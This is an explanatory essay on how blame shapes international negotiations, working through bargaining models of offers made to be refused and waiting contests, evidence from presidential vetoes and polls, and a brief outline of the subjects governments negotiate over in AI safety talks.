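# Blame in international negotiations and the talks on AI safety

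## How negotiations fail and how blame is assigned

When governments negotiate in front of an audience, they care about both the terms of the deal and who takes the blame if there is no deal. These concerns are usually compatible, since a government that wants a deal also wants to look as if it wants one. But a government can sometimes gain more from a rival's public refusal than from any treaty the rival would sign. Disarmament talks, peace talks and climate conferences have all raised the suspicion that a government wanted its rival to refuse, and governments now negotiate about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) before much the same audiences. When such talks fail, it is hard to tell whether the wish to blame a rival caused the failure or only shaped how people explained it afterwards.

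Suppose three states, A, B and C, are negotiating a ban on tests of a new missile. A has written the draft. One clause lets foreign inspectors into any military base at a day's notice, as often as they like. B refuses the clause and the talks end. A tells the press that B never wanted a ban, because a state with nothing to hide would have let the inspectors in. B replies that A knew no government of B could open every base, and wrote the clause for that reason. C, which would have signed, has the same draft and minutes as A and B, and cannot tell from them which is right.

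### The terms

C does not know what A and B would have settled for. Suppose A and B disagree only about the number of inspections a year. A would rather have no treaty than one with fewer than four, and B would rather have no treaty than one with more than six. C would accept any number. The agreement zone is the set of deals that every party whose consent the treaty requires prefers to no deal. Here it consists of four, five and six inspections. If B's maximum were three, the zone would be empty, and better diplomacy would not have produced a treaty.

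The zone depends on the status quo, meaning what each party gets if there is no deal. *Words of War*, a book on negotiation in wartime, illustrates this with a painter who wants at least $500 for a picture. She turns down $750 because she expects to find a buyer at $1,000 soon. If that buyer doesn't appear, she will take any bid of $500 or more, and may even go lower to recover some of her costs. Someone who saw only her first refusal would have misjudged the lowest price she would accept.

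Many international bodies work under a consensus rule, which lets any participant stop a decision by objecting. A participant that does this openly is a blocker. The rule gives C as much power over the missile treaty as A or B, but it also draws attention to whoever objects. Another state that dislikes the text just as much can keep quiet and let the blocker take the criticism.

The audience is everyone who watches a negotiation and can reward or punish the negotiators: voters, party elites, third countries and the press. Blame is an audience's judgement that a particular party is responsible for a failure, along with any harm that follows for that party. An audience can also change the status quo. *Words of War* gives the example of workers considering a strike for safer conditions. If the strike fails, the company may replace them. But if local newspapers are already covering the dispute,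 the company risks a scandal by firing anyone, so the workers have less to lose and can press harder.

The same thing can happen to A and B. If A's voters will cheer their government for standing up to B, having no deal becomes more attractive to A, and A may now sign only if it gets eight inspections. The agreement zone is then gone, although nothing about the missiles has changed. If B would be blamed for the failure, however, B might accept seven inspections to avoid that blame. So an audience can make a deal harder or easier to reach, depending on whom it is ready to blame.

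### Three explanations of failure

Negotiations may fail simply because no agreement zone exists, meaning that one party prefers its alternatives to anything the others could offer, whether or not anyone is watching. *Deadlocks in Multilateral Negotiations*, edited by the political scientist Amrita Narlikar, tests this and five other possible causes on a range of stalled talks. A summary from the University of Cambridge lists the others as mistrust made worse by uncertainty, a balance of power in which nobody dominates, badly designed institutions, worries about fairness, and domestic pressure. The contributors named the balance of power most often, with domestic pressure close behind, and usually found several causes at once. The list has no separate entry for the wish to see a rival refuse. That motive could fall under domestic pressure, but a researcher who starts from these six causes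 is not especially likely to look for it.

Talks can also fail when an agreement zone exists, because the parties misjudge each other or hold out for better terms. *Communication and Credibility in Multilateral Negotiations* (Parízek 2016) illustrates this with the Doha round, the World Trade Organization's attempt to liberalise trade. The round opened in November 2001, effectively collapsed in 2008 and by late 2015 had produced little beyond one small package. A negotiator who can claim that voters or a parliament limit what he can accept may extract larger concessions, so every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate those limits. The others know this and discount even true claims. At a workshop in 2010, the American negotiator, Michael Punke, said that his side could see the pain in the proposed deal more clearly than the gain, and that Congress would have to vote on it. His Brazilian counterpart,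 Roberto Azevêdo, replied that only the person who feels a pain knows how bad it is, and that Brazil also had a Congress.

A negotiator can back up such a claim by holding out while delay does more and more damage, or by committing himself in public, so that voters at home will punish a retreat. If everyone holds out, each side delays in the hope that the other concedes first. A public commitment helps the others to find the agreement zone, but if it lies outside the zone, the negotiator cannot easily retreat. Parízek argues that a state with interests spread over many subjects avoids public commitments, because naming its priorities would show groups at home which of them stand to lose. He tested the idea on ministers' statements from the 47 largest exporters at eight conferences between 1996 and 2011 and found considerable support for it, though he does not claim that it explains the whole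 deadlock. In the Doha round these states were mostly the richer ones, and an observer could easily have mistaken their vagueness for bad faith.

Parízek also remarks that talks of this kind often degenerate into accusations about who is responsible. These accusations are poor evidence about the cause of a failure, because they follow ordinary failures as well.

The remaining explanation is that a deal was available on its merits, but one party gained more from the other being seen to refuse than it would have gained from the deal. That party therefore makes an offer it expects the other to reject. *Words of War* takes the idea from the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who studied leaders already set on a fight. They made offers that looked reasonable but were designed to be rejected, then used the rejection to justify force. The book's own example is from the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49,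 when Israel's delegation at the United Nations helped draft a Security Council resolution urging the parties to negotiate a peace, even though Israel was gaining ground. The delegation expected the Arab states to reject the resolution, and they did. Criticism shifted to them while Israel continued its advance in the Negev.

Once we count the gain from blame, this third case also has no agreement zone, because A prefers B's refusal to any treaty B would sign. It differs from the other cases because A would have signed if there had been no audience. Historians cannot observe how the same talks would have gone in private, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

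### The signs

Each explanation leads one to expect different behaviour, and three things are worth checking.

| Explanation | Public and private positions | What happens if the other side accepts the offer | The refused clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement zone | Much the same: the refuser says no behind closed doors too | The author signs, but acceptance rarely comes | It matters a great deal to its author |
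| Misjudgement or holding out | Private positions are softer than public ones | The author signs, perhaps after trying for a little more | The author would trade it for something else |
| Gain from refusal | The author praises the offer in public and hopes in private for a no | The author withdraws it or adds conditions | The author has little use for it but will not drop it |

None of these signs is conclusive. A party may withdraw its own offer because the government has changed, or because the other side's acceptance looks like weakness and suggests that a tougher demand would have succeeded. Concern about looking weak is fairly common in wartime. *Words of War* finds that states negotiated on only about 17 percent of the days they were at war with each other, and attributes much of the lack of negotiation to this fear. Germany worded its 1916 peace offer confidently, but the Allies still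 read it as a sign that Germany was in trouble.

Private papers are better evidence, but they need careful reading too. A memorandum that predicts a refusal does not show that its author wanted one, because governments also make proposals on principle, knowing they will be rejected. The case that a government hoped to gain from a refusal is much stronger when its papers discuss what it would gain, or show officials worrying that the other side might accept.

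The refused clause is probably the most useful of the three, because outsiders can sometimes check it while the talks continue. If A needs inspections at a day's notice, it should be able to explain what it would miss with a week's notice. If A cannot explain this and still refuses a week's notice, B's version of events becomes more plausible.

A party's readiness to talk in secret also suggests that it is sincere, since a refusal that nobody sees can't be used to assign blame. Poland and Soviet Russia, at war in July 1919, failed to agree on a border, and their delegates arranged to meet again the next month under cover of Red Cross prisoner exchanges. *Words of War* treats the July round as a sincere attempt. In August 1920 the two governments met again in Minsk, as a battle for Warsaw was beginning. Both wanted to see who would win, and both set preconditions that they expected the other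 to reject. By October 1920, after the Polish victory, they had signed a peace protocol. Within about fifteen months, the two governments had failed in a sincere attempt, held sham talks and reached an agreement, so a judgement of bad faith has to apply to a particular round of talks rather than to a government in general.

### Negotiating for something other than a deal

In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), the American strategist Fred Iklé listed five purposes for which governments negotiate. The first four are to extend an existing arrangement, restore normal relations, redistribute something in their own favour, and create a new arrangement. The fifth is to gain what he called "side effects", now the usual term for results that do not depend on reaching an agreement, such as propaganda, delay, or intelligence about the other side. Talks that end without an agreement can therefore still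 be a success for one of the parties.

Iklé observed that governments hesitate to refuse even hopeless talks because parliaments, the public in allied countries and other governments praise those that attend and criticize those that stay away, often without looking much further. A government that negotiates for approval, he wrote, values negotiating "as the Pharisee values prayer". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister during the Falklands War of 1982, later complained of "almost intolerable pressure to negotiate for the sake of negotiation".

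A government can gain as much from delay in negotiations as from propaganda. In the 1970s several members of NATO wanted to cut their conventional forces. The United States did not want to make up the difference, so it proposed that the allies negotiate reductions with the Warsaw Pact instead. According to *Words of War*, both Washington and Moscow intended those talks to languish, and the NATO members largely kept up their military spending while they lasted. *False Negotiations* (Glozman and Barak-Corren, 2013) describes the general pattern, in which a party gains more by stalling until some outside change improves its position than by agreeing now. A party that stalls for this reason wants the talks to continue, whereas a government seeking to blame a rival wants them to break down over the rival's public refusal. The two motives leave quite different records, so it is a mistake to treat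 evidence of stalling as evidence of a plan to shift blame.

The core of Iklé's teaching, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Tools of Statecraft* (2008), is that a negotiator must repeatedly judge whether the other side wants the available terms or is using the talks as a battlefield. The danger is greatest when only one side is trying to accommodate the other.

*Words of War* finds Iklé's account of side effects cursory and tries to explain when governments will pursue them. It argues that outside pressure brings more governments to the table, sincere or not, because yielding to that pressure does not make them look weak. Clear results on the battlefield then make insincere talks less attractive, because the losing side can see that time will not help it. The theory is about wars and applies only partly to peacetime. Disarmament and climate talks have plenty of outside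 pressure but no equivalent of a lost battle, so one might expect insincere bargaining to last longer there.

Once talks are in trouble, negotiators have to protect themselves from blame, and the best catalogue of how politicians do this comes from research on domestic politics. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. As a result, he wrote, they keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find a scapegoat, pass the decision to someone else, or jump on the bandwagon, among other things. Hood, in *The Blame Game*, examined the same motive within government. According to a review on an LSE blog, he groups the strategies into three kinds: presentational strategies, such as spin or keeping a low profile; agency strategies, which move formal responsibility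 to another body; and policy or operational strategies, which shape what an organisation does so that there is less to blame it for. A diplomat who briefs reporters before the final session is using a presentational strategy, and one who sends a dispute to a committee of experts is using an agency strategy. Neither work is about diplomacy, and a foreign audience cannot vote a government out, so the incentives to avoid blame abroad may well be weaker. Hood also thinks that blame can be useful, since it can establish who was responsible.

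### What governments negotiate about AI

The AI talks concern the use of AI in weapons and frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Four subjects come up most often. Testing before release means a developer or a public body checks a system for dangerous abilities, and the disputes are over who does the checking and who sees the results. Notification of incidents means governments or companies warn one another when a system has caused serious harm or slipped out of its operators' control. Human control of weapons means a person, not a program, decides whether to use force. Limits on the pace of development would slow the building of more capable systems, for instance by capping the computing power used to train them.

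These subjects are unlikely to have equally large agreement zones. Either side gives up fairly little by promising to warn its rival after an accident. Under a limit on pace, the leader gives up part of its lead and the follower may have to stay behind, so either side could easily be sincere in refusing one.

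## Two bargaining models: proposals made to be refused, and waiting for the other side to give in

Two models from game theory help explain why talks fail when a deal was possible. In one, one side makes proposals that it wants the other to refuse. In the other, two governments both want a treaty but go without one for years because each is waiting for the other to give in. The two kinds of failure can look much the same from outside.

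### Why refusals need explaining

In the talks between states A and B on banning missile tests, every possible treaty can be placed on a line according to how strict it is, with the status quo of no treaty at 0. Each state has an ideal point, the strictness it likes best, and likes a treaty less the further the treaty is from that point in either direction. A makes one offer, which B can sign or refuse. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews a family of models built this way. It mostly discusses the American Congress, which writes a bill, and the president, who signs or vetoes it, but the same structure fits many other negotiations.

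If B's ideal point is 0.6, B will sign anything up to 1.2, because 1.2 is no further from 0.6 than having no treaty. Suppose A's ideal point is 1.5. If A knows B's ideal point, A offers 1.2 and B signs. B refuses nothing, but its right to refuse still matters a great deal, because without it A would impose 1.5. Cameron and McCarty point out that one therefore can't judge a veto's power by how often someone uses it.

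Refusals appear once A is unsure about B. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that B is accommodating, with its ideal point at 0.6, and a 20 percent chance that it is intransigent, with its ideal point at 0.1. An intransigent B would sign nothing stricter than 0.2. A can play safe by offering 0.2, or gamble on 1.2, which only an accommodating B would accept. The gamble gives A an average strictness of 0.96, so A gambles, and the talks fail one time in five. More generally, A gambles whenever the probability of intransigence is below (m − e)/(m − q), where m is the accommodating ideal point, e the intransigent one and q the status quo. With these numbers, A plays safe only if it thinks that probability is above 0.83.

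Here the talks fail because A misjudged B. A wanted a treaty, and would have offered 0.2 if it had known what B was like. Given another chance, A would usually come back with a weaker draft, which Cameron and McCarty call haggling. But if a refusal brings a better offer, an accommodating B may refuse a treaty it would prefer to no treaty, in order to seem tougher than it is.

### An offer written for the audience

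Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, removed A's uncertainty and still found refusals. In their model, the two negotiators know everything about each other, and only the audience is uninformed. It learns about B by watching what A offers and how B responds. They model Congress bargaining with the president in front of voters, but they also mention leaders in international negotiations, who have to appeal to politicians and voters at home. The published version, *The politics of blame* (2001), concludes that the audience's ignorance alone can prevent two fully informed negotiators from reaching a deal.

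Cameron and McCarty give a simple version, which is easy to retell for states. The audience does not know whether B is intransigent or accommodating, and puts the probability of intransigence at π. B wants to look accommodating and A wants B to look intransigent. Each government cares partly about the substance of the outcome and partly about B's image, and λA and λB are the weights that A and B put on substance. The payoffs are:

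A's payoff = −λA × (distance from the outcome to A's ideal point) + (1 − λA) × D

B's payoff = −λB × (distance from the outcome to B's ideal point) − (1 − λB) × D

D = v − πe − (1 − π)m

Here v is the audience's ideal point, and D is the distance between v and the position the audience expects B to hold. A large D is good for A and bad for B. The audience revises π, and therefore D, after seeing the offer and the answer.

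The ideal points remain 0.1 and 0.6 for the two kinds of B and 1.5 for A, and π remains 0.2. The audience's ideal point is 1. B cares mostly about substance, with λB at 0.8, and A mostly about image, with λA at 0.2. At the start the audience expects B's ideal point to be 0.5, so D is 0.5. If the audience becomes convinced that B is intransigent, D rises to 0.9.

Suppose that B is intransigent and A knows it. On substance alone, B would accept at most 0.2. But refusing a modest treaty would expose B, which costs it 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. B would accept a treaty 0.1 stricter to avoid that, so A could get a deal at 0.3. (This assumes that the audience learns nothing from seeing B sign a modest treaty, since either kind of B would sign one.) The deal would move the outcome 0.3 closer to what A wants, which is worth 0.06 to A given its weight of 0.2 on substance. Exposing B would raise D by 0.4,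 which is worth 0.32 to A given its weight of 0.8 on image, so A makes an offer that B must refuse.

However, A's offer has to be one that an accommodating B would accept. If A demanded a treaty at 5, no government would sign it, and the audience would learn nothing about B from the refusal. In the example, the strictest such treaty is at 1.325. An accommodating B would accept a treaty as strict as 1.2 on substance alone, and would go another 0.125 to avoid being mistaken for an intransigent B. The table shows what A gains from that ambitious treaty and from the modest one, compared with having no treaty and an audience that has learned nothing.

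| | A offers the ambitious treaty (1.325) | A offers the modest treaty (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| B is intransigent | B refuses; A gains 0.32 | B signs; A gains 0.06 |
| B is accommodating | B signs; A gains 0.185 | B signs; A gains 0.06 |

A does better with the ambitious treaty in both rows. B signs it if accommodating and refuses if intransigent, so the audience can reliably infer from a refusal that B is intransigent.

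According to Cameron and McCarty, this pattern is the only one in which refusals occur in equilibrium, that is, when everyone is doing the best they can given what the others do. They credit the proof to McCarty (2002), in *Presidential Vetoes in the Early Republic*, and it requires two conditions. The exposure condition is:

((λB − λA)/(λBλA)) × (1 − π)(m − e) > 2(e − q)

The condition ensures that A prefers exposing an intransigent B to making a deal with it. The right-hand side, here 0.2, is the strictest treaty that an intransigent B would sign on substance alone, measured from the status quo. On the left, (1 − π)(m − e), here 0.4, is how far the audience's opinion of B would move if B were exposed. The fraction in front, here 3.75, measures how much more A cares about image, relative to substance, than B does. The left-hand side is therefore 1.5, and the condition holds easily.

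If B cares about its image as much as A does, or more, the fraction is zero or negative and the condition fails. A government that cares a lot about its image will accept a much stricter treaty to avoid exposure. A gains more from that treaty than from embarrassing B, even though B's concern for its image might seem to make it an attractive target.

The credibility condition is:

2 > ((λB − λA)/(λBλA)) × π

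This condition ensures that A still wants an ambitious treaty when B turns out to be accommodating. Such a treaty has a drawback for A, because B frees itself of suspicion by signing. If A cared about almost nothing except image, it would rather offer an accommodating B the modest treaty, which any B would sign, and leave the audience suspicious of B. A would then propose ambitious treaties only when it expected B to refuse, and the audience could no longer assume the proposals were sincere. In the example the right-hand side is 0.75, so this condition holds as well.

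With the other numbers unchanged, both conditions hold when λA is between about 0.09 and 0.57. A does not have to be especially cynical to prefer a refusal, since even a government that puts slightly more weight on the substance of the treaty than on B's image will prefer one. An entirely cynical A would fall outside the range, because nobody would learn anything from its offers.

The result depends more heavily on what the audience already believes. If π is 0.9, exposing B changes opinion very little and is worth only 0.04 to A. The modest treaty would be at about 0.21 and worth slightly more than 0.04, so A takes the deal. The credibility condition already fails once π is above about 0.53, because an A facing an accommodating B then gains more from leaving the audience's suspicions in place than from an ambitious treaty. Cameron and McCarty therefore expect such refusals when the audience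 thinks well of B. For states, this suggests that a government with a good reputation has more to fear from a proposal made to be refused than a government that everybody already considers obstructive.

Groseclose and McCarty also expect such refusals on subjects that B cares about more than A does, and in election years, when both sides care more about appearances. They expect the audience's opinion of B to fall after a refusal, and they found such a fall in the approval ratings of American presidents. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2022) applies a related idea to treaties, comparing the proposals that governments make before and after an election at home.

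### What the audience gets right and what it misses

In this model, the audience is right to conclude from a refusal that B is intransigent, because only intransigent governments refuse. But if nobody had been watching, A would have offered a treaty at 0.2 and B would have signed it. The audience would have been better off too, since its ideal point is 1 and it ends up with nothing. So the failure required both B's intransigence and A's wish to expose it, and A can blame B without lying.

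An audience that understood the game could work out that A had passed up a deal, but it does nothing about this because the model gives it no opinion of A. Cameron and McCarty list this as one of the model's limits, since voters learn about the president's preferences but never about those of Congress. It seems to me the most serious limit when the model is applied to states.

Third countries do judge the state that writes the offers, and in the example even a fairly mild judgement would matter. A gains 0.26 more from exposing B than from making a deal with it, so A would make the deal if the audience's penalty for passing it up were larger than 0.26.

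An outsider also cannot easily tell this failure from an honest misjudgement. An A that is unsure about B and ignores the audience offers a treaty at 1.2 and loses it one time in five. An A that knows exactly what B is like and wants to expose it offers 1.325 and also loses the treaty one time in five. The drafts are nearly identical, but when B refuses, only the second A knew beforehand that it would.

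The model covers only one round, and a second would not show why A made its first offer. If A had misjudged B, it should come back with a more modest treaty. If A had wanted to expose B, it would have nothing further to gain from doing so, and the modest treaty would become its best offer too. Even an accommodating B might refuse the ambitious treaty if it foresaw this, and wait for the modest one. The wish to expose a rival therefore explains one failed conference better than it explains decades of deadlock, unless the audience forgets or a new one arrives.

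The model also assumes that the audience wants a stricter treaty than either kind of B does, but B's own voters may want a weaker one. Suppose the only audience is a public in B whose ideal point is 0, and B wants to look close to it. Looking intransigent then helps B. By the same arithmetic as before, the strictest treaty an intransigent B will sign falls from 0.2 to 0.1, whereas fear of exposure had raised it to 0.3. Most governments face both kinds of audience at once, and the model cannot combine their effects.

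Cameron and McCarty mention a related set of models by Eric Magar, in which politicians gain directly from taking a position, whatever the outcome. These models explain pure stunts, such as passing a bill that is certain to fail. Their weakness, Cameron and McCarty note, is that it is unclear why voters would reward a purely symbolic act. In Groseclose and McCarty's model, the audience does learn something from a refusal.

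### Waiting for the other side to give in

In many long deadlocks, nobody is trying to expose anyone. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, observes that states must first agree on which of many possible treaties to adopt, and then make sure that everyone complies with it. Earlier theorists concentrated on compliance and concluded that cooperation is easier when governments care about the future. Fearon showed that caring about the future can also make it harder to agree on a treaty.

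His model begins with a waiting contest, which economists call a war of attrition. In a simplified example, two states can share a gain of 10 a year, but they can choose between only two versions of the treaty. One version gives the first state 6 and the second 4, and the other reverses the shares. Until one side accepts the version it likes less, both get 0. Each government discounts the future at a rate r. If r is 10 percent, it values a gain next year about a tenth less than the same gain today.

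Governments bargain before they have to comply, so they think about compliance while they bargain. Suppose each state can gain 12 a year by secretly breaking the treaty until the other side notices, after which cooperation ends for good. The state receiving only 4 a year is more tempted to cheat. Under Fearon's enforcement condition, at a discount rate of 10 percent it will comply if the other side would catch it within about four years. At 2 percent it will comply even if detection takes about twenty years. Patience makes the treaty much easier to enforce, as the earlier theorists said.

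In the waiting contest, by contrast, patience makes a government more willing to hold out. A government that concedes now gets 4 a year from then on, so it gives up 4 by holding out for another year. If the other side concedes instead, the government gets an extra 2 a year permanently, which is worth 20 today at a discount rate of 10 percent. Holding out is then worthwhile if the other side concedes at a rate of at least about 20 percent a year. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the extra 2 a year is worth 100, and a rate of 4 percent a year is enough.

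In equilibrium, each side concedes at the rate that makes the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. A would wait if B were any more likely to concede, and would give in at once if B were any less likely. In the example, each side concedes at a rate of 2r, so their combined rate is 4r and the expected delay before the treaty is 1/(4r). The delay is 2.5 years when r is 10 percent and 12.5 years when r is 2 percent. The lower discount rate lets the parties tolerate a detection time five times as long, but it also makes the expected deadlock five times as long.

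Neither government gains from waiting on average. Because each is always indifferent between waiting and conceding, each ends up with what it would have had by conceding on the first day. The waiting uses up the whole prize, which is a fifth of the treaty's total value. This loss is the same at either discount rate because patient governments wait longer but lose less from each year of delay. People who would have benefited from the treaty but have no say in the talks may see it differently, since a deadlock of twelve years is much worse for them than one of two and a half.

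Neither state in this example is intransigent, and both prefer either version of the treaty to no treaty. Yet while the deadlock lasts, each can truthfully say that it has offered a treaty that would leave the other better off, and that the other has refused it. An audience that has learned to read refusal as a sign of intransigence will wrongly conclude that both states are intransigent.

### How far the waiting model can be trusted

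Fearon does not predict a long deadlock whenever governments are patient. The delays above come from the game's least efficient equilibrium, and in other equilibria one side gives in immediately. Delay also depends on the stakes. In an example Fearon gives, where the harm from going without a treaty is large compared with the difference between the two versions, the parties agree within a year about 63 percent of the time even in the least efficient equilibrium. With the numbers used here and the same discount rate of 10 percent, they would do so about 33 percent of the time.

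A more obvious objection is that the two states could split the difference and take 5 each. Fearon accepts that real governments can usually do something like this, and that in models where everybody is fully informed and any division is possible, agreement typically comes at once. He gives two reasons for keeping the simpler model. First, a government may need months to get its ministries and interest groups behind a position, which makes new offers hard to make. Second, when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a treaty, a state can wait to show that it can do without one. Under that uncertainty, some models that allow any division produce long delays and others do not, so theory alone doesn't settle whether being able to compromise would prevent delay.

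He also modeled the waiting contest when each government knows its own cost of going without a treaty but not its rival's. Governments with lower costs hold out longer and tend to win, and the expected delay still grows as the discount rate falls. This version is more believable than the one with full information, and the delay serves a purpose in it, since the parties learn by waiting which of them needs the treaty more.

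The trade rounds held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, fit the waiting model fairly well. In the Kennedy Round, the main concessions came in May 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress ran out. Fearon quotes the round's historian, John W. Evans, who thought this happened because the Americans waited until they were sure they could extract nothing more, while the others hoped the Americans could not risk a failure. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let even such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies.

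These cases may give a misleading picture of how often bargaining, rather than enforcement, is the obstacle. If governments expect that nobody could enforce a treaty, they have no reason to bargain hard over its terms, and researchers will have no serious talks to study. Fearon expects such governments to avoid the subject, discuss how monitoring might work, or sign vague commitments for other political purposes. A treaty that would not hold is also worth little to A, so A loses little by making a proposal meant to be refused. It would therefore be reasonable to look for such proposals where compliance is hardest to check.

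### Adding blame to the waiting contest

Fearon's model has no audience, but blame from one can be added as an extra cost of holding out. Evans argued that delay in trade talks makes it more politically damaging for any one state to appear to be the cause of failure, and that the parties need this pressure to settle. Suppose that blame from the press and third countries costs each side 2 a year for as long as the deadlock lasts. Waiting then costs each side 6 a year rather than 4, and at a discount rate of 10 percent the expected delay drops from 2.5 years to about 20 months.

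An audience that rewards firmness has the opposite effect. If each government's voters give it a reward worth 2 a year while it holds out, it loses only 2 a year by waiting, and the expected delay doubles to five years. If the reward is worth 4 a year or more, neither side has any reason to concede. Fearon does not consider this case, but his formula extends to it easily.

The formula is less helpful when the audience blames only one side. If blame makes A alone lose an extra 2 a year, the expected delay falls to two years, which sounds right. But B now concedes at a faster rate, and A wins the contest 60 percent of the time. This happens because A loses more by waiting, so B has to be more likely to concede for A to remain undecided between waiting and giving in. Few people would accept this as a forecast. In the version where each side's losses from waiting are private, a government that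 loses more from the deadlock gives in sooner, as a mediator who threatens to name the guilty party expects. The version with full information is a better guide to how long a contest lasts than to who wins it.

When more than two states are bargaining, a state that holds out risks missing the treaty altogether if the others can go ahead without it. Fearon notes that this risk works much like impatience. During the negotiation of the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that set up the European Community's single market, France and Germany hinted at a free trade area of their own whenever talks with Britain stalled. This threat only works against a state that the treaty can do without. Under a consensus rule, the others cannot go ahead within the same body without a state that blocks agreement, so that state can wait without fear of being left out, and blame is one of the few ways they can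 still put pressure on it.

### Tied hands and secret talks

A negotiator can also try to win the waiting contest by making himself unable to concede. In the classic account, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, because a party that cannot give way leaves the other side to choose between accepting its terms and having no deal. In the missile talks described earlier, A needed at least four inspections a year and B would accept at most six. If B's parliament will ratify no more than four, B gets the treaty it likes best, but if the limit is three, there is no treaty.

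The political scientist Robert Putnam developed this into a general description of diplomacy in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He described negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and also with parties, ministries and interest groups at home. A treaty is worth signing only if it can win approval at home. If many possible treaties would win approval, an agreement is more likely, but foreign governments can more easily push the leader towards the ones he likes least. Putnam also distinguished governments that break their word on purpose from those that cannot get a treaty ratified, though foreign governments may find it hard to tell which has happened.

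Leaders who lack a stubborn parliament can commit themselves by announcing a demand in public. Leventoglu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, modelled what happens when both sides can do this. Suppose two governments are dividing 10, and would take 5 each if both kept quiet. If only one announces a demand, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both do, they still get 5 each, but each loses 1 for breaking a promise to its voters and ends up with 4. Each government does better by announcing a demand, whatever the other does, so both announce and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. The numbers are illustrative, but they have the structure that Leventoglu and Tarar found when the two sides face similar penalties for backing down.

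In that model, public demands reduce what governments gain from a deal. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, a later paper on the same mechanism, finds that they can also prevent a deal. When both sides in its model of a crisis use public commitments as leverage, war becomes possible even though neither is uncertain about the other. Both papers conclude that governments have a good reason to negotiate in secret. Groseclose and McCarty's model supports the same conclusion, since in private talks A would offer an intransigent B the modest treaty.

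The waiting-contest model weakens the case for secrecy. Secret talks remove the praise for holding out, but they also remove the blame, and if Evans was right about trade rounds, fear of that blame eventually helps bring the parties to settle.

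## Whom audiences blame: evidence from approval ratings, experiments and press coverage

Blame can affect bargaining only if audiences notice a refusal and hold it against someone. Most of the evidence that they do comes from American politics, where a president's veto is a public refusal and pollsters regularly measure the president's approval.

### Vetoes and approval ratings

*The politics of blame* tests Groseclose and McCarty's model against presidential approval ratings from 1956 to 1992. After a president vetoed a major bill, approval fell by about two percentage points, roughly twice the effect of a one-point drop in GDP. The model predicts this fall, but voters might also have been annoyed at losing a bill they liked, or disliked seeing a president overrule Congress. The fall also does not show that Congress wanted the veto.

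Observers should have seen a veto coming if Congress was hoping for one, but been unsure about the bill's fate if Congress had misjudged the president. To find out which was more common, Gilmour, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, read what three national newspapers and a congressional weekly reported as each vetoed bill cleared Congress. He covered six congresses from the Reagan, Bush and Clinton presidencies, all periods of divided government. Leaving out minor bills, he counted 78 vetoes. Observers had called 30 of them certain or expected, the president had threatened another 17, and only 13 were in doubt. The remaining 18 were surprises or bills with enough support that Congress might have overridden the president.

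To check whether reporters predict vetoes too freely, Gilmour applied the same method to 86 fairly important and contested bills that became law. Observers had not predicted that any of these bills was certain to be vetoed, and only one had passed under a veto threat.

Few of these vetoes therefore happened because Congress misjudged the president, but Gilmour counts only 28 of the 78 as likely attempts to shift blame. In those cases the bill had no real chance of becoming law and dealt with a subject, such as the minimum wage or family leave, that appealed to voters the majority hoped to win over. Many of the other predictable vetoes were of spending bills passed by the new Republican majority of 1995. The Republicans wanted Clinton to sign those bills and overestimated their power to make him do so.

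Gilmour himself decided which subjects qualified, and he had argued for the blame explanation before he tested it. The political scientist Charles Cameron, who attributes most vetoes to misjudgement, found only five clear cases of blame-seeking between 1945 and 1992. Gilmour counted 17 in the last six years of that period. The two evidently disagree about what a clear case is, and the same disagreement is likely over any failed treaty.

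Gilmour also found twelve occasions since Eisenhower on which a president vetoed two very similar bills. In seven of them, observers had foreseen both vetoes. These cases are hard to reconcile with the one-round blame model, in which Congress gains nothing by exposing the president a second time. Gilmour argues that Congress provokes a second veto in case the public forgets the first, and may then pass a weaker bill to avoid looking idle.

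### Which voters object, and to whom

*Presidents' Vetoes and Audience Costs* (Rice and Kernell, 2019) collects 36 poll questions, asked between 1947 and 2015, on whether the president should carry out a threat to veto a particular bill. On average, 39 percent of respondents said yes and 48 percent said no. In the 15 questions for which answers could be separated by party, support for the veto averaged 54 percent in the president's own party, 43 percent among independents and 29 percent in the opposing party. Much of the opposition came from people who were unlikely to support the president anyway, so a president can lose little support by annoying them.

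The answers also depended heavily on the bill. Only 10 percent wanted Clinton to veto a Democratic plan to extend prescription drug coverage, but on nine of the 36 questions, at least half of respondents wanted the veto. In *By All Means*, Reeves, Seo and colleagues (2016) similarly found in six survey experiments that people were much more willing to let a president use the veto when the public agreed with the president's position. A government that refuses a treaty its own voters dislike may therefore face no political penalty at home, even if the refusal looks very bad abroad.

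Voters also care who wrote the bill. In a 1999 Gallup poll that Rice and Kernell reanalysed, 51 percent of Democrats wanted Clinton to veto an $800 billion Republican tax cut, but only 26 percent wanted him to veto a $300 billion Democratic one. The two bills differed in size, so authorship can explain only part of the gap.

The blame model includes no penalty for the side that writes the offer, but there is now some evidence of one. *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?* reports a survey experiment in which people who learned that Congress had provoked a veto were more likely to blame Congress for the bill's failure, as were people who knew more about politics. Both results held when the researchers controlled for party and presidential approval. A proposal made to be refused therefore works best on an audience that does not know its author expected the refusal, so the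 government that refuses it has a strong reason to make that known.

### The price of backing down

A government under pressure to accept a deal must also consider what its voters will think if it gives way. Trager and Vavreck measured this for military threats in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. Each respondent read one version of a story in which a foreign government masses troops on a smaller neighbour's border, then judged how the American president had handled the crisis.

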